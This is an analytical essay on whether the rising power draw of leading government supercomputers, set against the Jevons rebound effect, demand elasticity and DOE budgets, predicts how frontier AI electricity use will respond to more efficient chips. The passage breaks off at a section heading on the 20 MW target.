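# Does the history of government supercomputers predict how frontier AI will respond to new hardware?

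## What does the government supercomputer record show?

A supercomputer runs calculations too large for ordinary computers, such as climate models or simulations of nuclear weapons. It does this with thousands of connected processors, though early machines relied on one exceptionally fast processor. Specialists call the machines at or near the top of the world rankings leadership supercomputers. Usually a government pays for such a machine, a public laboratory houses it, and many scientific or defence users share it.

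Since the 1970s, the leading supercomputers have become tens of millions of times more efficient, but the leader of 2026 draws several hundred times as much power as the leader of 1976. Many people infer that better chips will not reduce the electricity use of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time and the computing systems that train and run them. That inference holds only if laboratories funded by public appropriations and companies funded by revenue and investors respond to better chips in the same way. It also depends on the supercomputer record itself, which is messier than the usual summary.

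### Speed, power and efficiency

The standard test of a supercomputer's speed is Linpack, also called HPL. The machine solves a dense system of linear equations, and its score is the number of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part) it completes per second (Our World in Data, 2025). Linpack uses 64 bits for each number. Scores are given in "flops", short for floating-point operations per second. A megaflops is a million flops, and each of the next units, gigaflops, teraflops, petaflops and exaflops, is a thousand times the one before, so an exaflops is a billion billion operations per second.

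The TOP500 ranks the 500 fastest machines whose owners submit a Linpack result. According to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*, Erich Strohmaier and Hans Meuer compiled the first list for a seminar in Mannheim, after they gave up on a fixed definition of "supercomputer" and chose a measure that changes with the technology. A new edition has come out every June and November since.

Power draw is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in kilowatts (kW), megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). A machine that draws 40 MW all year uses about 350 gigawatt-hours. R&D World, a trade publication, calculated that Aurora, an American supercomputer that draws 38.7 MW, uses as much electricity as about 31,000 American households. Energy efficiency is speed divided by power draw, measured in flops per watt.

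### From the Cray-1 to LineShine

Most long comparisons begin with the Cray-1, the world's fastest computer from 1976 to 1982 according to the Computer History Museum's *The Cray-1 Supercomputer*. Two sources support the 115 kW power figure that writers often repeat without a citation. Russell (1978), in *The CRAY-1 Computer System*, gave the input as approximately 115 kW with the largest memory fitted. The National Center for Atmospheric Research, an American public laboratory, gives the same number in *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3* for its own machine, which it bought for $8.86 million and kept for nearly 12 years. Russell lists the 115 kW among the physical features of the mainframe, so the figure excludes the disks, the older computer that fed it work and perhaps some of the cooling plant.

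LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, is at the other end. It ranked first in June 2026, with 2.198 exaflops at about 42.2 MW (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026), and kept first place in November (TOP500, 2026).

In the table below, the figures for the machines of the 1990s and 2000s come from TOP500's *CM-5/1024*, TOP500 (1996), TOP500's Earth Simulator entry, TOP500 (2006) and TOP500's *November 2007* (2007). Fugaku's figures come from R&D World, and Frontier's from *Green HPC* by Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024). Those for El Capitan and LineShine come from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The last column is speed divided by power.

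| Machine | Date of figures | Technology | Speed | Power (kW) | Megaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 (US) | 1978 | One vector processor, which applies an instruction to a whole row of numbers | 138 megaflops (not Linpack) | 115 | 0.0012 |
| CM-5 (US) | June 1993 | 1,024 SuperSPARC processors | 59.7 gigaflops | blank | |
| Numerical Wind Tunnel (Japan), then No. 2 | Nov 1996 | 167 Fujitsu processors | 229 gigaflops | 498 | 0.46 |
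| Earth Simulator (Japan) | 2002 | 5,120 NEC vector processors | 35.9 teraflops | 3,200 | 11 |
| BlueGene/L (US) | June 2006 | 131,072 IBM cores | 280.6 teraflops | 1,433 | 196 |
| BlueGene/L, enlarged | Nov 2007 | 212,992 IBM cores | 478.2 teraflops | 2,329 | 205 |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 2020 | Fujitsu Arm processors | 442 petaflops | 29,900 | 14,800 |
| Frontier (US) | 2023 | AMD processors plus graphics chips (GPUs) | 1.194 exaflops | 22,703 | 52,600 |
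| El Capitan (US), No. 1 until June 2026 | 2026 | AMD chips that combine processor and GPU | 1.809 exaflops | 29,690 | 60,900 |
| LineShine (China) | June and Nov 2026 | 304-core processors, no GPUs | 2.198 exaflops | 42,220 | 52,100 |

Power draw rose about 367-fold from the Cray-1 in 1976 to LineShine 50 years later. That is an average of 12.5% a year, or a doubling roughly every six years.

Several supercomputers took the lead while drawing less power than the machines they replaced, contrary to the popular story that each leader draws more than the last. BlueGene/L ran almost eight times as fast as the Earth Simulator on less than half the power. Lawrence Livermore, the laboratory that owned it, then kept adding to it, with three upgrades in all according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2004 to November 2007*, but even the final version drew less power than the Earth Simulator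 had. Frontier took the lead from Fugaku with about a quarter less power. Power probably fell a third time in 2018, when the American machine Summit displaced China's Sunway TaihuLight. R&D World puts TaihuLight above 15 MW, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives Summit 13 MW on a broader measure that also counts cooling.

These dips make the growth rate depend heavily on the starting point. Growth to LineShine is about 11% a year measured from the Earth Simulator in 2002, and about 18% measured from BlueGene/L in 2006. The rate over the whole half-century is roughly 12–13% a year, but that figure doesn't describe individual decades well.

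### The growth identity

Because efficiency is speed divided by power, power is speed divided by efficiency. The same holds for growth:

growth factor of power = growth factor of performance ÷ growth factor of efficiency

Between the Cray-1 and LineShine, performance grew about 1.60× a year and efficiency about 1.42× a year. Dividing the first by the second gives the 1.125× annual growth in power found above. Power falls when efficiency grows faster than performance. From the Earth Simulator to BlueGene/L, performance rose 7.8× and efficiency 17.5×, so power fell to 0.45 times its earlier level. From Fugaku to Frontier, performance rose 2.7× and efficiency 3.6×, so power fell to 0.76 times its earlier level.

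In the latest handover, by contrast, efficiency fell. LineShine is 1.22 times as fast as El Capitan but only 0.85 times as efficient, so it uses 42% more power. With El Capitan's efficiency, it would have needed about 36 MW instead of 42 MW. Nearly half of the rise in the leader's power therefore came from the lead passing to a country with a less efficient chip, not from owners using an efficiency gain to build a faster machine.

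The identity is an accounting relation, so it holds whether laboratories bought more speed because each watt delivered more of it, or would have bought that speed anyway and better chips only kept the power bill down. Telling which explanation is right requires knowing how the buyers decided.

### Did performance grow 1.45× or 1.7× a year?

Two growth rates for the performance of the largest TOP500 supercomputer are incompatible. Pilz and colleagues, who compare AI machines with traditional ones, write that it grew 1.45× a year between 1994 and 2023, citing Benhari and colleagues. The end points of the list give 1.70× a year, because performance rose from the CM-5's 59.7 gigaflops in June 1993 to LineShine's 2.198 exaflops in June 2026, a factor of about 37 million in 33 years.

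If the speed of the fastest supercomputer had grown 1.45× a year, the fastest machine in June 2026 would reach about 12 petaflops. LineShine, the actual leader, is about 180 times faster.

Benhari and colleagues report "an average doubling time of 1.87 years" (1.45× a year), but don't say whether it describes the No. 1 machine or the average of the whole list, both of which appear on the same chart. Another table in the paper gives growth over three four-year periods from 2010 to 2022. Multiplied together, these figures make the No. 1 machine about 430 times faster (1.66× a year) and the 500 machines together about 111 times faster (1.48× a year). The 1.45× therefore looks like a rate for the whole list, though the paper doesn't confirm this. It may describe only the list's slower recent years, since Benhari and colleagues find a clear break in growth in 2013.

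Growth in the leaders' speed also slowed, though not to 1.45× a year. It was about 1.87× a year from the CM-5 to the enlarged BlueGene/L in late 2007, and about 1.57× a year from then to LineShine.

Dividing annual growth in speed by annual growth in efficiency gives growth in power only when all three figures describe the same machines on the same dates. Mismatched figures can produce a convincing wrong answer. Pilz and colleagues also take from Benhari and colleagues an efficiency gain of 1.31× a year, which describes the most efficient machine on each list between 2013 and 2023, usually not the fastest one. Dividing speed growth of 1.45× by 1.31 gives power growth of 11% a year, which appears to confirm the long-run figure, but the agreement is a coincidence. Dividing the leading machine's 1.70× by the same 1.31 gives 30% a year, and power did not grow that fast. Between BlueGene/L in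 2007 and LineShine in 2026, speed grew 1.57× a year and efficiency 1.35×, so power grew about 17% a year.

### Weak points in the series

Entry to the TOP500 is voluntary. Owners measure and report their own results "with almost no independent checks" (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025, *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*). Chinese institutions largely stopped submitting in 2023, according to TechSpot (2026), so Frontier and El Capitan were the fastest machines entered, but not necessarily the fastest in existence. LineShine had never appeared on the list before it ranked first.

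A larger gap is that most hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large fleets of data centres, do not submit their machines to the ranking, and these are the companies whose behaviour people want to predict. Microsoft is an exception, with its Eagle system at No. 7 in June 2026. The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, during a period of record spending on AI hardware, and Tom's Hardware concludes that the vast majority of new machines never reach the ranking. The series is a record of public laboratories partly because private owners did not take part.

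The TOP500 power figures also describe a machine running Linpack, and they generally leave out the rest of the facility. Pilz and colleagues count the whole facility's peak requirement, including cooling and power conversion, and put China's Tianhe-2 at 24 MW. R&D World, using TOP500 data, says only that the upgraded version exceeds 15 MW. A TOP500 figure and an AI company's announced megawatts therefore probably measure different quantities.

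Efficiency also depends on the test. On HPCG, a benchmark closer to the irregular memory traffic of real scientific programs, LineShine reaches 22 petaflops, about 1% of its Linpack score. LineShine leads the table and El Capitan is second, but El Capitan is more than twice as fast on a mixed-precision test, at 16.7 exaflops to LineShine's 7.92. That test allows the shorter numbers that AI chips handle best, so its arithmetic is closer to what AI systems do.

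Data for the early years are sparse. The TOP500 gives no power figure for the CM-5 or for the leader of November 1996. Semiconductor Engineering's *Supercomputing Efficiency Lags Performance Gains* (2023) reports that the list began including power data in 2008, so the figures the site now shows for older machines were presumably added later. The Cray-1's 138 megaflops come from separate benchmark studies of the 1970s, not from today's Linpack. An error of a factor of two at the start would shift the 50-year growth rate by only about one and a half percentage points, so the broad picture holds, but short-run comparisons before about 2005 are unreliable.

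Looking only at the leading machine also uses one system to represent a whole sector. Benhari and colleagues' 2025 paper finds that the average electricity use of the listed systems hardly changed from 2014 to 2018, then climbed until 2023. By their earlier count, the combined speed of the 500 machines grew about 4.6-fold over those first four years, so efficiency kept pace with speed across the sector. Comparing the first and last leaders doesn't show this. The sector's total electricity use also depends on how many machines run and for how many hours, and the leader's power draw doesn't account for either.

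### Four claims

Applying this record to frontier AI means making four predictions. Some could be right and others wrong, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

- Direction: the leader's power does not fall when the technology changes. The 50-year trend supports this, while BlueGene/L and Frontier are plain exceptions at the level of single handovers.
- Rate: the leader's power grows slowly, at something like 12% a year. For government machines this is the best-measured of the four, within the range of 11% to 18% that different starting points give. AI is already the awkward case, since Pilz and colleagues find that the power needs of leading AI systems doubled every year from 2019 to 2025.
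- Mechanism: owners spend the savings from better chips on more computing. The history of BlueGene/L fits, because its owner took a machine that used less than half the power of its predecessor and then enlarged it until power had risen by more than 60%. But the growth identity is silent on motive, and most of the case for this claim has to come from elsewhere.
- Ceiling: practical limits hold the leader's power down. A projection from 2011, cited by Benhari and colleagues, allowed up to 100 MW for the first exaflop machine. American planners aimed for about 20 MW, and Frontier came in at 22.7. The five machines above an exaflop in 2026 range from 15.8 MW, for Germany's JUPITER, to LineShine's 42.2.

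## When does more efficient hardware raise electricity use?

The claim that owners use the savings from better chips to do more computing resembles an argument made about coal in 1865. In *The Coal Question*, the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who feared that Britain would exhaust its coal, argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would lead the country to burn more of it. He called the opposite expectation "wholly a confusion of ideas".

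Jevons treated an industry's coal use as the number of plants times the average amount of coal each one burns, so total use rises whenever the number of plants grows by a larger factor than coal use per plant falls. He argued that when a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, iron-making becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of pig iron falls, people buy more of it, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the old ones save. Even if coal use does not rise within the iron industry, he thought, cheaper iron stimulates other industries that burn coal.

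Jevons's best figures come from Scotland, where the coal needed per ton of iron fell to less than a third while the total burned rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. He also described Thomas Savery's early steam engine, which used no coal because it wasted so much heat that nobody could afford to run it.

Jevons's multiplication matches the growth identity for power draw, but he also argues that efficiency lowers costs, which lowers prices and attracts buyers. Better chips raise electricity use only if sellers pass the savings on through lower prices and buyers then increase their use of computing by enough to outweigh the efficiency gain.

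### Rebound and elasticity

Economists call the lost part of an expected energy saving the rebound effect. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, gives the usual formula:

rebound = (1 − actual reduction in energy use ÷ expected reduction) × 100%

Chips that halve the energy per calculation should halve electricity use if the amount of computing stays the same. The rebound is the share of that expected saving lost to extra computing. If electricity use falls by only 30%, the rebound is 40%. If it doesn't fall at all, the rebound is 100%. Above 100%, electricity use goes up, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox.

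The strength of the buyers' response is the price elasticity of demand, written ε. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, define it as

ε = −(P ÷ Q) × (dQ ÷ dP)

where P is the price, Q the quantity bought, and dQ ÷ dP the change in quantity for a small change in price. The minus sign makes ε positive, since quantity rises when price falls. At ε = 1.5, a 1% price cut sells about 1.5% more, so total spending rises. At ε = 0.5 it sells about 0.5% more and spending falls. Hull and Sattath apply this to Jevons's engines: fuel use falls if demand is inelastic (ε below 1) and rises if it is elastic (ε above 1). That rule is right when fuel is the whole cost of the product, an assumption they make for their own main result and relax in an appendix. For AI it is badly wrong.

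*A Microeconomic Framework for Evaluating Energy Efficiency Rebound and Some Implications* (Borenstein, 2015) distinguishes two ways efficiency can increase energy use. In the substitution effect, people switch towards the service that became cheaper. In the income effect, they spend some of the money they save on things that use energy. An elasticity for computing includes both effects on computing itself, but not the electricity used by whatever else people buy with the savings.

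Estimates of rebound for whole economies are meant to include every effect, and they vary widely. The United States studies that Santetti surveys range from 13% to 104%. In Santetti's own models, the American rebound is close to 100%, and the savings are gone within about three years. Those models include energy use, economic activity and energy prices but no direct measure of efficiency, so an unexplained drop in energy use is counted as an efficiency gain. A mild winter would also produce such a drop, and the return to normal weather would then look like a complete rebound. Heun, Semieniuk and Brockway (2025), in *Energetic and Economic Aspects of Rebound, Part I*, write that the field still lacks the solid analytical foundations needed to measure rebound. None of these percentages can simply be applied to AI.

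### A model of computing demand

A small model is more useful here than a borrowed percentage. Let the cost of one unit of computing be

p = k + c × w

where k is the hardware and buildings needed for that unit, c is the price of electricity, and w is the energy the unit takes, cooling included. Let the quantity that buyers want be

Q = A × p^(−ε)

where A is the level of demand at a given price. It rises when buyers find new uses for computing or have more money to spend. Power draw is then proportional to Q × w, or A × w × p^(−ε).

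With A held fixed, better chips push power in two directions. Lower w reduces it directly, and lower p raises it through demand. The two cancel at one particular elasticity:

break-even ε = log(factor by which w falls) ÷ log(factor by which p falls)

The break-even price elasticity of demand is 1 only when price and energy per unit of computation fall by the same factor. If price falls by a smaller factor than energy, the break-even elasticity is higher, so buyers must respond more strongly to the lower price before electricity use rises. If price falls by a larger factor, electricity use can rise even when elasticity is below 1.

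The model sets the price equal to the cost, but Borenstein shows that the size of the rebound changes when sellers charge something other than the cost of one more unit. The model also lets k and w change independently, while a new generation of chips nearly always changes both. An efficiency gain that cost nothing would lower w and leave k alone. In *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner point out that studies assuming a costless gain reach very different conclusions from studies of a particular policy.

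### How much of the cost is electricity?

The answer depends heavily on electricity's share of p. A model by the research organisation Epoch AI implies a share of about 7%, compared with the 10% or so that discussions often assume. The model covers a typical data centre owned by an American hyperscaler, with 1 GW of computing equipment built around Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 servers, and puts the total cost at $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the equipment runs at 71% of its rated power on average, and that the whole site draws 1.14 watts for each watt that reaches the computers. The site would then use about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $0.59 billion, or 7% of the total. theCUBE Research, an industry analyst firm, reads the same 7% from Epoch AI's model and puts servers at 60%.

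Epoch AI estimates an annual cost of about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Electricity is about 4.5% of the first figure and 8.4% of the second. Doubling the electricity price instead would raise its share to about 13%. Electricity is not the main cost in any of these cases.

theCUBE Research calls the 7% figure a trap, partly because spending on chips dominates the denominator. The objection has some force for an owner whose chips are already in place. The purchase price is then sunk, and electricity is a much larger part of what it costs to run the machines for another hour. For an owner deciding how many chips to buy, which is the decision that sets future power draw, 7% is the relevant number.

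### The buyer with a fixed budget

A laboratory that receives a set sum each year and spends all of it on computing buys Q = B ÷ p, where B is the budget. This is the demand curve above with A = B and ε = 1. Its power draw is therefore proportional to

B × (w ÷ p)

which is the budget times the number of watts each dollar buys. The government supercomputer record is thus one special case of the model, to the extent that the laboratories really did work to fixed budgets. On a flat budget, the growth rates from the Cray-1 to LineShine would mean that the cost of a calculation fell 1.60× a year while its energy fell only 1.42×, so each dollar bought about 12.5% more watts every year.

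Epoch AI's figures show the same relation for AI. At $8.5 million a year per megawatt, an annual budget of $8.5 billion supports 1 GW, however fast the chips are. Chip efficiency affects the electricity use of a buyer with a fixed budget only by changing the cost of equipment per megawatt. An earlier version of the model gave $10.8 million per megawatt, so the same budget would now support 27% more power. Some of that difference comes from the servers, since the earlier version used Nvidia's older DGX H100 machines, but Epoch AI also changed the size of the site from 100 MW to 1 GW and updated other costs. The difference is therefore only weak evidence that equipment is getting cheaper per megawatt.

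### What happens when chips improve tenfold?

The table gives the factor by which power changes in three cases, assuming electricity is 7% of the starting cost and A stays constant.

| What falls, per unit of computing | Price of computing | Power at ε = 0.5 | Power at ε = 1 | Power at ε = 1.5 | Break-even ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost and energy, both tenfold | −90% | 0.32× | 1× | 3.2× | 1 |
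| Energy only, tenfold | −6% | 0.103× | 0.107× | 0.110× | 35 |
| Hardware cost tenfold, energy threefold | −88% | 0.98× | 2.9× | 8.4× | 0.5 |

When the hardware cost and energy needed for a given task both fall tenfold, the price also falls tenfold, and power changes by a factor of 10^(ε−1). The rebound is 24% at ε = 0.5, 100% at ε = 1 and 340% at ε = 1.5. Most people who invoke Jevons have this case in mind. Better software fits it well, because a program that needs a tenth of the operations for the same task needs a tenth of the chip time and a tenth of the electricity.

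A chip that saves only energy has little effect on the price of computing, because electricity is only about 7% of the cost. A tenfold efficiency gain cuts the price by about 6%, so demand rises little and power use falls by about 89% at ε = 1. The elasticity would have to be about 35 for power use to break even. With the assumed 10% electricity share, the price falls 9%, power use still falls about 89%, and the break-even elasticity is about 24. For small gains, the break-even elasticity is lower, at one divided by electricity's share, but that is still about 14 with a 7% share. The elasticities for cloud computing that Hull and Sattath cite range from about 0.5 to 1.2. A saving on the electricity bill therefore cannot by itself raise AI's electricity use through the price, and the rebound from a tenfold gain would be under 1%.

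If hardware cost falls tenfold and energy per computation only threefold, power rises to 2.9 times its original level at ε = 1 (2.7 times if electricity is 10% of cost). An elasticity of about 0.5 is enough to keep power from falling. The cheaper hardware causes the increase. With the same fall in hardware cost and no improvement in energy, power would rise to 6.1 times its original level, so the efficiency gain roughly halves power use. Because cheaper and more efficient computing usually arrive in the same product, the increase is easily mistaken for backfire from the efficiency gain.

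Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues make the strongest recent version of the Jevons argument about AI in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025). They name two conditions for a direct rebound, better efficiency and elastic demand, and expect that even hardware 10 times and software 1,000 times as efficient would lead to more computing instead of lower electricity use. But a rebound also requires the efficiency gain to lower the price by roughly the same factor. The thousandfold software gain would do this, but a tenfold gain in calculations per watt would not unless the cost of each calculation also fell.

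### Does demand run out?

The model also assumes that the elasticity ε stays the same however far the price falls. Hull and Sattath note that this isn't true of a straight-line demand curve. If elasticity is 1.5 at the starting price and the price then falls tenfold, buyers on a straight-line curve want 2.35 times as much computing, while buyers with a constant elasticity want about 32 times as much. If energy per unit also fell tenfold, power use would drop by about three quarters on the straight line and more than triple on the constant-elasticity curve. Buyers on both curves respond almost the same way to a small price cut, so we couldn't tell from a good measurement of elasticity today which curve AI is on.

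Wiesner and colleagues think AI's demand for computing has no saturation point. They argue that earlier uses of computing ran into the limits of their markets or of human attention. Reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, keep improving as they get more computing, so any efficiency gain can go into longer reasoning. Their evidence is that accuracy rises with computing and that companies have announced enormous building plans, but neither measures how demand responds to price.

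Their description of the returns also suggests a lower elasticity than "virtually unbounded" demand would imply. They write that performance keeps improving with exponential investments in computing, which means each further step up in quality takes a multiple of the computing used so far. Suppose each step is worth the same to the buyer. The value of one more unit of computing is then proportional to 1 ÷ Q, where Q is the amount already used. The buyer stops where that value equals the price p, so Q is proportional to 1 ÷ p. This gives ε = 1, the same as a fixed budget. Demand never saturates in this case, but power stays level when hardware cost and energy per unit of computing fall in proportion. For more efficient hardware to raise electricity use, something else must hold, such as later steps in quality being worth more than earlier ones. That could happen if a model goes from assisting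 a worker to doing the job, but this is a claim about the value of AI, not about how much computing it can use.

### The buyer with a full grid connection

Some buyers want more electricity than they can get. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes AI as a power-limited industry, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. For an owner in this position, the connection sets the power draw and the chips set how much computing comes out of it:

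Q = available power ÷ w

If a site already uses all the power its connection can supply and energy per unit of computing falls tenfold, the owner runs ten times as much computing on the same megawatts. The rebound is 100% whatever the elasticity of demand, because the site was short of power before and still is. Efficiency is also worth far more to this owner than to an ordinary buyer, for whom electricity is 7% of the cost. Chips that need half the energy would cut the ordinary buyer's costs by 3.5%, whereas this owner could double the computing it sells.

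A site that fills its power connection will keep using the same amount of power after a large efficiency gain only if chips also get cheaper per calculation or the owner can raise much more money. Epoch AI's 1 GW site costs $8.5 billion a year, of which about $7.9 billion is everything except electricity. If energy per unit fell tenfold and hardware cost per unit stayed the same, filling the gigawatt again would take ten times the hardware and cost about $80 billion a year in total. An owner without that money would leave part of the connection idle, and its budget would again limit its electricity use. If hardware cost per unit also fell tenfold, the refilled site would still cost $8.5 billion a year.

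More efficient hardware can't raise electricity use at a site that already draws all the power it can. It can still raise use across an industry over several years, because more computing per megawatt makes each new megawatt more valuable.

### Price response or growth in demand?

The analysis so far holds A fixed, but in practice A changes all the time. People find new uses for AI, investors put in more money, and rivals feel they have to keep up. Some of this would have happened even if chips had not improved. The effect of better chips on electricity use is the difference between actual use and what use would have been without them, and nobody observes the latter.

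The largest AI sites illustrate the problem. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record computing capacity every seven months. That is about 2.3× and 3.3× a year, so computing per watt grew about 1.43× a year. We assume for simplicity that the price of computing fell at the same 1.43× a year. The table shows how fast A must then have grown for each elasticity. Without better chips, the price would not have changed, so power would have grown at the same rate as A.

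| Assumed ε | Growth in A, and in power without better chips | Actual growth in power | Effect of better chips on power, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75× | 2.3× | 16% lower |
| 1 | 2.3× | 2.3× | none |
| 1.5 | 1.92× | 2.3× | 20% higher |
| 3.3 | 1× | 2.3× | 130% higher |

Every row fits the data perfectly because the trend gives only one equation for two unknowns. A rapid rise in AI's electricity use is therefore equally consistent with more efficient chips having slowed the rise and with their having driven it.

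The older evidence is ambiguous in the same way. Wiesner and colleagues report that between 2010 and 2018 the world's data centres did 550% more computing on about 6% more electricity. People usually call this a success for efficiency, since energy per unit of computing fell about sixfold and offset nearly all the growth. But with everything else held equal, the rebound formula gives a rebound of 107% for the same figures, which is a small backfire. Both readings are arithmetically correct, but they differ on how much of the extra computing people would have wanted anyway, in years when video streaming and cloud services were spreading.

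Jevons's example of Scottish iron has this weakness too. He attributed the tenfold rise in coal use to the coal saved per ton of iron, but in the passage he quoted in support, from *Progress* (1851), Porter attributed the growth of the iron trade only "in some part" to the more economical furnaces.

Adding price data to the trend doesn't separate the effect of falling prices from other growth in demand, because demand also affects prices. When AI firms all want chips at once, chips become scarce and expensive, so price and quantity rise together, and a naive calculation would suggest that higher prices make buyers want more. Growing demand also funds the research that makes the next chips more efficient. And if someone invents an application five years after computing became cheap enough for it, the resulting growth looks unrelated to price, even though the price fall made it possible. Jevons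 gave the example of the steam plough, which in 1865 was still only on the verge of being cheaper than horses.

The best way to solve this problem is to find a price change whose cause is unrelated to demand, or a buyer whose A we can observe. Government laboratories come close to being such buyers, because A is the budget when a buyer's budget is fixed, and legislatures publish what they appropriate.

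## Why did government machines' power grow slowly?

We can use public records to check how fixed a laboratory's budget is. The best-documented buyer is the US Department of Energy, which owns three of the five machines above an exaflop (Frontier, El Capitan and Aurora) and publishes its budget requests, calls for bids and contract values.

### How Oak Ridge bought Frontier

Frontier is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, in one of the leadership computing facilities that the Department of Energy runs under a 2004 law. Researchers from universities, industry and federal agencies compete for time at these facilities. Computer scientists and government agencies began planning for an exaflops machine soon after Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, passed one petaflops in 2008, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *The Road to Exascale* (2021). Frontier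 reached the top of the TOP500 ranking 14 years later, in 2022.

A purchase starts with a statement of mission need, which sets out the science the next machine must make possible and when the current one will reach the end of its life. For its exascale machines, the department wanted five times the sustained performance of Summit, the Oak Ridge machine that ranked first in 2018.

The laboratory then asks manufacturers for proposals. Oak Ridge does this jointly with Argonne and Lawrence Livermore under the name CORAL. The Department of Energy's science office and its nuclear weapons agency had agreed to make such purchases together, according to the department's *CORAL Update for ASCAC* (2014). On 9 April 2018 the three laboratories asked for at least two exascale machines at $400 million to $600 million each, and a possible third would have brought the total to $1.8 billion. The department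 said in *Secretary of Energy Rick Perry Announces $1.8 Billion Initiative for New Supercomputers* (2018) that future amounts were "subject to congressional appropriations".

The department has to ask Congress for that money every year. The Department of Energy's *FY 2020 Congressional Budget Justification* (2019) requested $920.9 million for the department's scientific computing programme, about half of it for exascale computing. The request also covered mathematical research, a national science network, the running of three computing centres and site preparation at Oak Ridge. That preparation included more power and cooling capacity for Frontier, so the department had to budget for the extra capacity before the machine arrived.

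On 7 May 2019 the Department of Energy (2019) announced a contract worth more than $600 million with the manufacturer Cray for a supercomputer and the development of its technology. On 13 August it announced a contract for another, El Capitan. According to the Department's *DOE's NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019), Cray would deliver El Capitan in late 2022 for work on the nuclear weapons stockpile. El Capitan reached first place among the world's supercomputers only in November 2024.

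The department did not specify whether the prices in these totals were fixed, but the bidding rules treat the budget as fixed and the size of the machine as adjustable. Frontier's bidders had to offer a design that the laboratory could scale up or down. The rules for Frontier's successor, since named Discovery, are more explicit. In the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Technical Requirements Document for OLCF-6* (2023), the laboratory asks each bidder to price an increase and a decrease in the size of the machine, and it chooses among these options at a later decision point. The fixed-budget buyer in the model above behaves the same way.

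The same limited budget pays for electricity and hardware. Discovery has a maximum lifetime budget that includes design, site preparation, maintenance and operations. Oak Ridge compares bids on total cost, including power and cooling, and requires the machine to run within the facility's utility budget. At the electricity price in Epoch AI's model, a machine continuously drawing Frontier's current 24.6 MW would cost about $18 million a year to power, or $90 million over five years, which is 15% of Frontier's contract price. Under the lifetime limit, a bidder with a less efficient chip has less money left for hardware.

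Like Oak Ridge, Los Alamos National Laboratory and NERSC, the department's computing centre in Berkeley, set lifetime funding limits for their next machines (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5*, 2024; NERSC, 2024).

A shortage of scientific work did not limit the machines' power. Oak Ridge reports that researchers consistently ask for more time than its main allocation programme can give them, so the laboratory could have filled a larger machine.

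### Were the budgets flat?

Budgets for flagship machines rose a great deal. The table converts prices to 2019 dollars using American consumer prices. The Cray-1 price is what NCAR paid. The Next Platform's *Bidders Off And Running After $1.8 Billion DOE Exascale Super Deals* gives the prices of Titan and Summit, Frontier's two predecessors at Oak Ridge, and a 2022 article in the same publication gives Fugaku's.

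| Machine | Year used for prices | Reported price | In 2019 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 at NCAR | 1977 | $8.86 million | $37 million |
| Titan | 2012 | $99 million | $110 million |
| Summit | 2018 | $205 million | $209 million |
| Frontier | 2019 | over $600 million | over $600 million |
| El Capitan | 2019 | $600 million | $600 million |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 2020 | $980 million | about $970 million |

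A machine's power equals its price times the watts bought per dollar, so we can split the growth in power between the two. From the Cray-1 in 1977 to Frontier in 2022, power rose roughly 214-fold. The real price rose about 16-fold, or about 6.4% a year, and the watts bought per real dollar rose about 13-fold, or about 5.9% a year.

Watts per dollar grew at only about half the rate that would have been needed on a flat budget, and legislatures made up the difference by increasing budgets. If the budget had stayed at $37 million in real terms, the same change in watts per dollar would have produced a flagship of about 1.5 MW.

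The split is approximate because the Cray-1's 115 kW covers only the mainframe, while Frontier's price includes technology development. The contract price also leaves out much of what the government spent. CIO's *U.S. wants 50x gain in solving science problems* gives an estimated total cost of about $3 billion for an exascale system, taken from the department's planning documents. Counting the omitted spending would attribute even more of the growth to budgets.

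Budgets explain nearly all of the growth in power over the last decade. Frontier cost about 2.9 times as much as Summit in real terms. Pilz and colleagues put Summit's whole facility at 13 MW, and The Next Platform puts Frontier at 29 MW "when fully burdened", which is 2.2 times as much. Watts per dollar therefore fell by about a fifth. Some of that fall may reflect a broader contract, because bidders for Frontier had to include the entire storage system, which was optional for Summit.

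Frontier and El Capitan are the clearest comparison because the department signed both contracts within about three months of each other, with the same manufacturer and for about the same sum. El Capitan arrived later with newer chips. It is 34% faster than Frontier but only about 11% more efficient, so it draws 21% more power.

Japan's Fugaku shows that a machine's power use does not always rise in proportion to its budget. It cost at least 50% more than Frontier but draws only about 20% more power. The Next Platform attributes the high price to Fugaku's custom design, which uses specially made processors instead of graphics chips for all its computing.

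Budgets may now be levelling off. In 2022 the department asked manufacturers for ideas for machines that would do five to ten times as much real scientific work within a power limit of 20 to 60 MW. The Next Platform read the request as a hint that the price should stay near Frontier's, which it put at $500 million. If so, the price would stay flat while the permitted power could double.

### The 20 MW target

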